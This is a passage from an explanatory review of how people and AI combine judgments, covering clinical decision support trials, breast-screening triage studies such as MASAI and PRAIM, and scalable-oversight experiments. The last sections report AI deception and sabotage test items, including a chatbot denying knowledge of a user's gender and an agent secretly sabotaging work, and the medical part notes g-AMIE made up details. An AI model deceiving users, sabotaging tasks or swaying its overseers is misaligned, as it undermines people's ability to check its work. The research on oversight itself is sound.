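A randomized trial then tested the tool's effect on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit.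 The notes again looked better, with reviewers more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool.

The weak point in this trial seems to have been clinicians' response to the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified 72% of the time. The researchers had added no incentives to use the tool. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4o, but better advice would not help much if clinicians responded in the same way.

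### Does the senior person correct the errors that remain?

Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which the full chain worked as intended. Njeri, a Penda clinician, would have sent a child home if AI Consult had not raised a concern. Njeri instead referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Neither Kenyan study included a senior clinician in the workflow, so neither provides an estimate of how often specialists confirm or reject such referrals.

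Google tested senior oversight more directly, but with an AI in the junior role. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A senior doctor later edits both and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

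Actors played the patient in each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a doctor early in independent practice. All three groups worked under the same rules. The senior doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, did not know which group had done each interview.

| Who interviewed the patient and wrote the draft | First-choice diagnosis right | Overall quality after oversight rated favorably | Scenarios in which the senior's edits improved the diagnosis |
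|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 53.3% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

The seniors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better. Independent doctors judged that the edits improved the diagnostic part of the note in 4 of the 60 scenarios, made no difference in 43 and made it worse in 13. The edits generally improved the human drafts. Vedadi and colleagues point out that regression toward the mean could explain this pattern, since better drafts have less room to improve and more room to get worse.

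The seniors also approved some messages that contained errors. They approved 48 of the 60 messages from early-career doctors, whose first-choice diagnosis was right in only 32 scenarios. Even if every helpful edit had corrected a wrong diagnosis, some of the approved plans would still have been based on wrong diagnoses.

Besides checking the diagnosis, the seniors consistently removed details that g-AMIE had made up, often added urgent referrals, and improved its follow-up plans. Unlike in a real clinic, they could not question the patient themselves. The human interviewers had not been trained in this unusual format, which required doctors to withhold the advice they would normally give. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well these professionals perform in ordinary practice. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an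 earlier study.

The experiment varied who did the first step and kept the second step the same, so it compared (AI, expert) with (assistant, expert). No group had a nurse practitioner or a young doctor work with the AI before the senior saw the case, so the experiment didn't test a workflow with all three.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) was a follow-up with real patients, who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit they had booked. A physician watched each conversation live, ready to protect the patient, and the patient's own doctor received a transcript and summary before the visit. This gives the AI's work two human checks, but a physician has to watch the whole conversation, which g-AMIE's delayed review was meant to avoid.

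In Nigeria, the senior physician started from scratch instead of editing a draft, so the junior's errors could not influence the physician's plan. That does not protect against errors that both would make anyway. Laboratory tests showed that 10.9% of the patients tested for anemia probably had it, and both the health workers and the physicians failed to order a test for about nine in ten of these patients. The model's advice led health workers to order over 50% more anemia tests, but almost none of the extra tests found the missing cases. On malaria, the physicians' experience let them order fewer than half as many tests as the health workers while missing only slightly more cases.

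### Sending the second reader only some of the cases

A senior person's time is limited, so a workflow may send them only one kind of case. Under the *AND rule*, the second reader judges only the cases that the first called abnormal. Under the *OR rule*, they judge only those that the first called normal. The second reader's answer is final under both rules, so the AND rule reports a fracture only if both readers see one, and the OR rule reports one if either does.

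Let s₁ and s₂ be the two readers' sensitivities (fractures caught) and c₁ and c₂ their specificities (healthy patients cleared). If they make unrelated errors, the results are

```
              sensitivity               specificity
AND rule      s₁ × s₂                   1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)
OR rule       1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)      c₁ × c₂
```

Suppose all four figures are 80% and 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture:

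| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fractures missed | False alarms | Second readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 80% | 80% | 20 | 180 | 0 |
| AND | 64% | 96% | 36 | 36 | 260 |
| OR | 96% | 64% | 4 | 324 | 740 |

The formulas are the same whichever reader goes first, so the order changes which scans each reader sees but not the final answers. If the junior or the AI goes first under the AND rule, the senior reads 260 scans instead of 1,000, but never sees a fracture that the first reader missed. In practice, the order could still affect accuracy, because a second reader who knows the rule also knows what the first reader decided. Shared mistakes weaken both rules. If the second reader always agreed with the first, each rule would leave sensitivity and specificity at 80%.

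*Validating Kasparov’s Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis* (Papale, Lopiano and colleagues, 2025) simulated these and other rules. Sixteen radiologists each looked for fractures in 18 X-rays, and the researchers combined the radiologists' answers with those of a simulated AI that was right 89% of the time. The AND and OR rules did well on the measures they were meant to improve. Variants in which a third observer settled disagreements in favor of higher sensitivity or specificity reached extreme values on one measure but did worse on the other.

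Three other rules had the highest accuracy, 91% to 92%, compared with 82% for a majority vote. They settle disagreements based on which observers are more accurate or more confident. One lets a lone dissenter overrule the other two observers if the dissenter's accuracy is higher than their average. When the AI is the dissenter, it overrules any two radiologists whose accuracy averages less than 89%, so some of the gain may come from following the AI. The best rules were only two or three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone.

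Papale and colleagues mainly aimed to test *Kasparov's law*, named after the former world chess champion. It holds that a weak human with a machine and a good process beats a strong human with a machine and a worse process. They split the radiologists at the median accuracy. The less accurate half did better under "superior" protocols than the more accurate half did under "inferior" ones.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers called a protocol superior if it beat the radiologists' own baseline on at least two of three measures (accuracy, sensitivity and specificity), and inferior if it fell short on at least two. So they compared weak readers using protocols already known to score well with strong readers using protocols known to score badly. A fairer test would pick the protocols on one set of X-rays and compare them on another. All 16 radiologists were fully qualified,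 so "weak" here means a below-average specialist, not a junior. The simulation does show that the choice of protocol can matter as much as the difference between the better and worse halves of a group of radiologists.

### What AI does to the value of a second opinion

Two experiments with medical students in China found that people's mistakes don't necessarily become more alike when everyone consults the same AI. If they did, a second opinion would catch fewer of them.

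In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), students with no experience of reading scans attended a lecture and a short workshop on diagnosing lung cancer. They then judged 30 CT scans, half of which showed cancer. The first experiment randomly assigned 336 students to see an AI's output during the workshop, while judging the scans, at both stages or at neither. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%).

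In the second experiment, 240 students judged the last 15 scans without AI. One group had used AI on the first 15, and another had seen only the AI's outlines and probabilities during the workshop. The researchers then drew random committees of three students from the same group and took each committee's majority answer.

| AI help | Individual students | Committees of three | Committees if errors were unrelated |
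|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| None | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| In training only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| While judging only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| In both | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| *Second experiment, last 15 scans* | | | |
| None | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| Limited AI output in training | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| On the first 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% |

In the first experiment, committees of students were 8 points more accurate than individual students when they judged scans with AI, but only 2 points more accurate without it. Individual students never beat the AI on average, even when they had it in both phases, but committees of students who had it in both phases beat it by about 6 points.

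Accuracy alone does not show that students who had AI only while judging caught 9 percentage points fewer cancers than those with no AI, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Only students who had AI in both training and testing improved on both measures. Training with the AI made them more willing to accept its correct answers. They rejected these 16% of the time, compared with 23% for students who first used the AI on the test scans. It did not make them noticeably more likely to accept wrong answers, since both groups rejected about two-thirds of those.

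Students with AI made fewer errors, and their errors overlapped less. When a student without AI misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 students in the group misread it too. If their mistakes had been spread evenly across the scans, the average would have been about 27. For students who had AI only while judging, the average was 26, compared with 21 if their mistakes had been spread evenly. He and colleagues suggest that students working with AI develop their own private rules for reading scans. A simpler possible explanation is that the AI was right on many of the scans that most students got wrong, so following it especially reduced the most common mistakes.

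The second experiment supports the learning effect more clearly than the effect on diversity. Students who had used AI on the first 15 scans were 10 percentage points more accurate on the rest than students who had never used it, although this shows only what they retained over one set of scans. Their committees were wrong 7% of the time, compared with the 4% expected if members' errors were unrelated. Committees of students who had never used AI were wrong 18% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. The gap between actual and expected errors was therefore smaller in percentage points for the students who had used AI, but larger relative to their committees' error rate.

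The committees also contained only novices who had attended the same lecture, and none of them knew they were giving a second opinion. A senior radiologist would tend to make different mistakes, so the value of a senior's second opinion might change by a different amount, or even fall, once the junior used AI.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered 13 of them correctly (68%). All the students first answered alone. Some then saw the chatbot's answer and decided by themselves, while the others decided in teams of four. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer before discussing the puzzle, and others discussed it first.

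| Who decided | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individuals with the chatbot | 69% |
| Teams that discussed the puzzle first | 75% |
| Teams that saw the chatbot's answer first | 79% |

Only a few teams took part, and none of these results differs from the chatbot's own accuracy by more than chance could explain. The comparison of the two orders is also unfair, because the teams that started with the chatbot had two minutes to discuss its answer and the others had one minute.

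In Natali and colleagues' study, the teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer gained more from the chatbot than from discussion. Combining their members' separate answers, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 50%. Discussion raised it to 58%, and a further minute with the chatbot's answer raised it to 75%. The two effects can be separated only in these teams, and the result counts against the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful aid to human performance. These teams were also less likely than the others to accept the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, and more likely to reject it when it was right.

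## What has AI triage done in breast cancer screening?

In a Swedish randomized trial of more than 100,000 women, AI triage cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers. Most of the studies described so far are small or reuse previously recorded answers, but in breast screening researchers have followed very large numbers of real patients. They have mainly compared radiologists who use AI with radiologists who don't, so there is much less evidence on whether radiologists using AI do better than the AI alone.

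### Double reading and three ways to change it

Most organized screening programs in Europe use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, the two read independently, and if either finds the mammogram suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. This works like the OR rule followed by a filter, because either reader can send a mammogram forward and the conference removes most false alarms.

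The two readers spend most of their time on scans of healthy women. In PRAIM, a German study described below, radiologists held a conference on about 118 of every 1,000 women, recalled 42, took biopsies from 10 and found cancer in 6. A program can use AI to reduce this work in three ways:

| Use of the AI | People who read each scan | Largest possible saving in readings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one reader | One | Half |
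| Settle the confident cases and refer the rest | None if the AI is confident, otherwise two | More than half, if the AI is confident often enough |
| Choose between single and double reading | One or two, depending on the AI's score | Just under half |

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same scans, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist with the AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250 (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* reports a simulation with 306,839 British mammograms, in which a second person read a scan only if the AI and the first reader disagreed. Reading work fell by 42.5%,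 and detection barely changed, from 8.1 to 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women.

### Decision referral on old scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the second option on German screening records from 2007 to 2020. Their AI gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. It clears scans below a lower threshold and marks those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist judges the scans in between without seeing the AI's output.

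The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of cancer-free scans scored below it. They then tested the system on scans from two sites that had played no part in its development:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
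| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, clearing the most scans | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, catching the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist on both measures overall, but better on the scans where it was confident. At the main setting, the workflow therefore did better on both measures than either the radiologist or the AI alone. Raising the lower threshold saves more work and avoids more false alarms, but the AI then clears more scans that contain cancer. Lowering the upper threshold catches more of the cancers that a radiologist would miss, but causes more false alarms.

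These results show what the AI could add to a single reader, but they don't show that a single reader with AI could replace two. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so double reading would score 100% on this measure of sensitivity. The study was also a simulation that assumed nobody would correct the AI's confident decisions and radiologists would judge the remaining scans as they had in the past. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

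### PRAIM: a tag and an alert

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the PRAIM study, which followed the use of Vara's AI system at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists still read every scan, and the AI only advised them. It used an AI-first design for the least suspicious scans, which it tagged "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it used a person-first design called a *safety net*, an alert that appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the scan to be normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

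The analysis covered 461,818 women. In the AI group of 260,739, at least one of the two readers used the system. The alert appeared for 2,233 women in this group, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. They recalled 541 of those women and found 204 cancers, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only follow-up can show how often they were right to do so.

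After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts (1.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group). In some women these cells would never spread, so some of the extra diagnoses may have led to unnecessary treatment. Radiologists found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 4.8 in the control group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

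The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. Some used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This left the control group with a larger share of the suspicious scans. The researchers noticed this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given its readers and its tag, and gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

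Without the weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the weighting, a problem that random assignment would have avoided. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method with a placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect of AI on detection. It gave a difference of 0.8%, but the margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way.

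### MASAI: one reader or two

The MASAI trial did assign women at random. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe its design and early results, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final ones. The trial took place at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis includes 105,915 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10:

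| Risk score | Readers | What the readers received besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | Nothing |
| 8 or 9 | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% of risk, within score 10 | Two | Marks, and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Readers could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of the reading. Just 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, so nearly all the women in the AI group had a single reader.

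| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. These cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial narrowly met this goal. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive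 and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as description.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031), but sensitivity can rise even if no interval cancer is prevented. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/420 in the AI group and 262/355 in the other group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

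Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have produced two groups with similar numbers of cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the 65 may be cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, in which case AI led to earlier diagnosis. Some might never have caused symptoms, and chance may explain part of the difference. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more low-grade carcinoma in situ, the kind least likely to need treatment. The next screening rounds should show whether the AI group goes on to have fewer cancers.

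The benefit may have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without for the first 80,033 women. Combined with the final totals, these rates imply roughly 7 and 4.5 per 1,000 for the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. But the later rates are based on only about 150 cancers, so the apparent growth could be due to chance.

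### Which part of the MASAI workflow helped?

MASAI tested several changes together. Besides reducing the number of readers, the researchers showed radiologists each scan's risk score, marked suspicious areas and told radiologists to recall most women in the highest-risk group. The trial provides strong evidence for the combination but can't show how much each change contributed.

Removing a second reader can't by itself find more cancers, so the AI's scores, marks and recall instruction must have added more detections than the missing readers would have. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every scan with AI support and no triage. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%. The study compared these women with women screened earlier, so its evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's, but it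 suggests that AI support can help without changing the number of readers.

Hernström and colleagues also intended the risk scores to anchor radiologists' judgment, making them slower to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancer in women with high ones. The researchers call this "a beneficial bias". A program that adopted the triage but hid the scores and marks from radiologists would be using a different workflow, so it couldn't count on the same results.

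MASAI's control group received the standard practice in this part of Sweden. According to Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, this is unblinded double reading, in which the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. If second readers tend to follow first readers, they catch fewer mistakes, so independent double reading, as used in Germany, might be harder to beat. Most of MASAI's 16 radiologists were also experienced, and the trial used a single AI system and one make of mammography machine. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, but they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

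### Did the radiologists improve on the AI?

MASAI showed that AI-supported screening was at least as good as double reading, but the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. It therefore can't establish complementarity, which would require the radiologists and AI together to do better than the best of them alone. If the AI alone could have found 85% of the cancers with the same specificity, the radiologists' involvement reduced sensitivity, even though the workflow outperformed two radiologists.

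Some indirect evidence suggests that the radiologists contributed. The AI placed 655 mammograms in the highest-risk group, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women despite the instruction. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the actual 1,110. Most of those 400 would probably have been false alarms, since the whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers. But an AI working alone could use a different cut-off, so this doesn't show how well the best version would have done.

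ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to a direct test. Schiaffino and colleagues report that the AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists but did not surpass them, whereas one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. Eisemann and colleagues report that this pairing also recalled 4% fewer women. These results suggest that radiologists and the AI complement each other, but the pairing found only 11 more cancers than two radiologists did. Scans that the AI flagged also went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, so even the "AI alone" strategy involved human judgment.

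### Newer trials and routine use

Britain's EDITH trial will test replacing the second reader with AI in screening 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions further randomized trials in Norway and Australia, and notes that some Swedish and Danish programs already use AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI in Denmark's program, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. This comparison was not randomized, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

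A large cut in screen reading may save only a small share of radiologists' time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that screen reading makes up about 9% of radiologists' work in Norway, so cutting it by 44% would save about 4% of their time. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that the AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

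A triage rule also needs thresholds that suit the local scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, without influencing care. The data differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to recalibrate the thresholds. In triage, a poorly calibrated threshold changes how many women get a second reader. MASAI's designers expected about a tenth of mammograms to score 10, but the actual share was 7.2%.

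AI can also refer a woman to a different test instead of another reader. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results of ScreenTrustMRI, a study of women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. This is good evidence that MRI helps women whom the AI selects. Finding out whether the AI selects them better than other methods do would require a direct comparison.

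### Scans that nobody reads

In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist read every scan. In a *Lancet* statement republished by ecancer, Gommers cautions that the MASAI results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. Letting the AI clear scans unread would save more work but miss some cancers, and PRAIM's records give some idea of how many. The AI tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women anyway and found 20 cancers, about 1% of all cancers found in the group. If nobody had read those scans, 1,885 women would have avoided a false alarm and 20 cancers would have gone undetected at screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with double reading, with 15% fewer recalls.

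The count of 20 cancers may be too low, because radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged scans and 30 seconds for scans with no tag or alert. In the control group, where radiologists did not see the AI's predictions, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI classified as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The difference is only weak evidence that the tag led radiologists to miss cancers, because the numbers are small, radiologists chose the groups themselves, and those who saw the tag did not recall fewer of the women whose scans the AI classified as normal.

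A Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms reached a similar estimate from old records. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) summarizes the result as about 70% less reading, with 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed. A program that keeps one reader for every scan can't save more than half of its readings, so a saving this large would leave many women's scans unread by any person.

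AITIC, a study in Córdoba, Spain, tested this approach on 31,301 women. The AI strategy left low-risk scans unread, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy excluded about two-thirds of the scans from human reading and found 15% more cancers than double reading, while recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. As with MASAI, the strategy combined triage with AI support for the readers, so the extra cancers aren't evidence that leaving scans unread improves detection. According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, every scan also went through standard double reading, so two people still read the scans that the AI strategy left unread.

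## Do these workflows help people check the work of AI systems?

These workflows sometimes help, but the gains so far are small, and help from an AI can make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Oversight has much the same structure as the medical workflows, except that the case is the work of an AI, such as a factual claim, a household robot's plan or the record of what a software agent did with someone's email. A person judges whether the work is right or safe, and a second AI can judge it too or help the person do so.

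Developers need these judgments because they train and test models partly on human ratings. If raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training will reward both. *Amplified oversight*, which many researchers call scalable oversight, uses AI to extend human judgment so that people can keep supervising models whose work they couldn't check alone. Two of its methods are familiar from medicine: choosing between a person's judgment and an AI's on each case, as a deferral rule does, and giving the person an AI assistant.

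### Checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers to users. Online raters and an AI fact-checker each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took its most common rating, and used the share of valid runs that gave this rating as its confidence.

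The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and rating did much better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked best. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had rated correctly, with no sign of harm on sentences it had rated incorrectly (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). The whole workflow reached 91.3% accuracy with majority votes from raters who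 had this evidence.

Some of that last gain may come from practice, because the final group could include people who had taken part before. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer clearly helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, rating and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

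The method worked less well on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

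Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into subtasks, so that people could answer the parts it was unsure of. This did not improve results on deception. When given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

### Where people and AI make different mistakes

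*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test, with 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Jain led all three projects, so they are not independent. For some items, raters judged whether a robot should refuse a dangerous household task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a software agent was secretly sabotaging its work. Other items covered facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning, fairness and the choice between two chatbot replies.

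Three unaided people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Compared with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Perfect selection, the case-by-case benchmark, would be right on 78.0% of the items, since at least one side was right on that many. A real selection rule could not be expected to reach that figure, because many of the questions had only two answers to choose from, so some of the 12.7% will be lucky guesses that no rule could predict.

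Even so, people complemented Sonnet better than another AI did. On the 3,163 test items, unaided people and Gemini 3 Flash were almost equally accurate (64.6% and 64.9%). If the better answer were always chosen, Sonnet and Gemini together would reach 74.9% accuracy, while Sonnet and people would reach 79.1%. Some of the difference comes from the robot tasks. On one group of these, people correctly refused 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at avoiding needless refusals, by 15 tasks to one.

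### Why help reduced useful corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help, both adapted from Xu and colleagues. In *top-N assistance*, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so that raters wouldn't simply pick the model's top answer.

In *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers, and they answered the remaining parts. Gemini then either divided the question further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. Gemini had to explain how each part related to the overall question, to avoid the gardening problem.

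| Help | Human accuracy where the model was right | Human accuracy where the model was wrong | Human accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | up 7.3 points | 36.7% to 20.6% | 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | up 11.5 points | 36.2% to 21.8% | 62.5% to 64.5% |

With subtasks, people became more accurate overall but less useful as a check on Gemini. Based on the table, the accuracy of perfect selection between Gemini and people would fall from 76.6% to about 71%. For Sonnet and people with candidate answers, it would fall from 78.0% to about 72%. On detailed plans for dangerous household tasks, human accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

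Raters who saw candidate answers often missed the right one. On one set of deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. In one of these questions, a chatbot had given health information as if the user were male, then denied knowing anything about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's top answer was that the denial was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its candidates agreed, although the correct answer was also on the list.

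Subtasks were meant to make people think through the parts the AI found difficult, but they often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts. In a comparison of two chatbot replies, it answered a series of smaller questions, mostly in favor of the reply it preferred, which made its single opinion look like several pieces of evidence. All three raters who saw these answers chose that reply, whereas all three unaided raters had chosen the other.

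The assistants were also weaker than the standalone models on the factual and cultural questions, where only the standalone models could search the web. Candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions, and bad advice may explain much of that drop. On the fairness questions, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected aided and unaided judgments in separate online studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, for instance, the unaided group had 11 people and the subtask group had 43. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Some answers counted as wrong may also be defensible, because raters who compared chatbot replies couldn't see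 the earlier conversation, while the person whose preference defined the right answer had taken part in it.

### Why routing by confidence added so little

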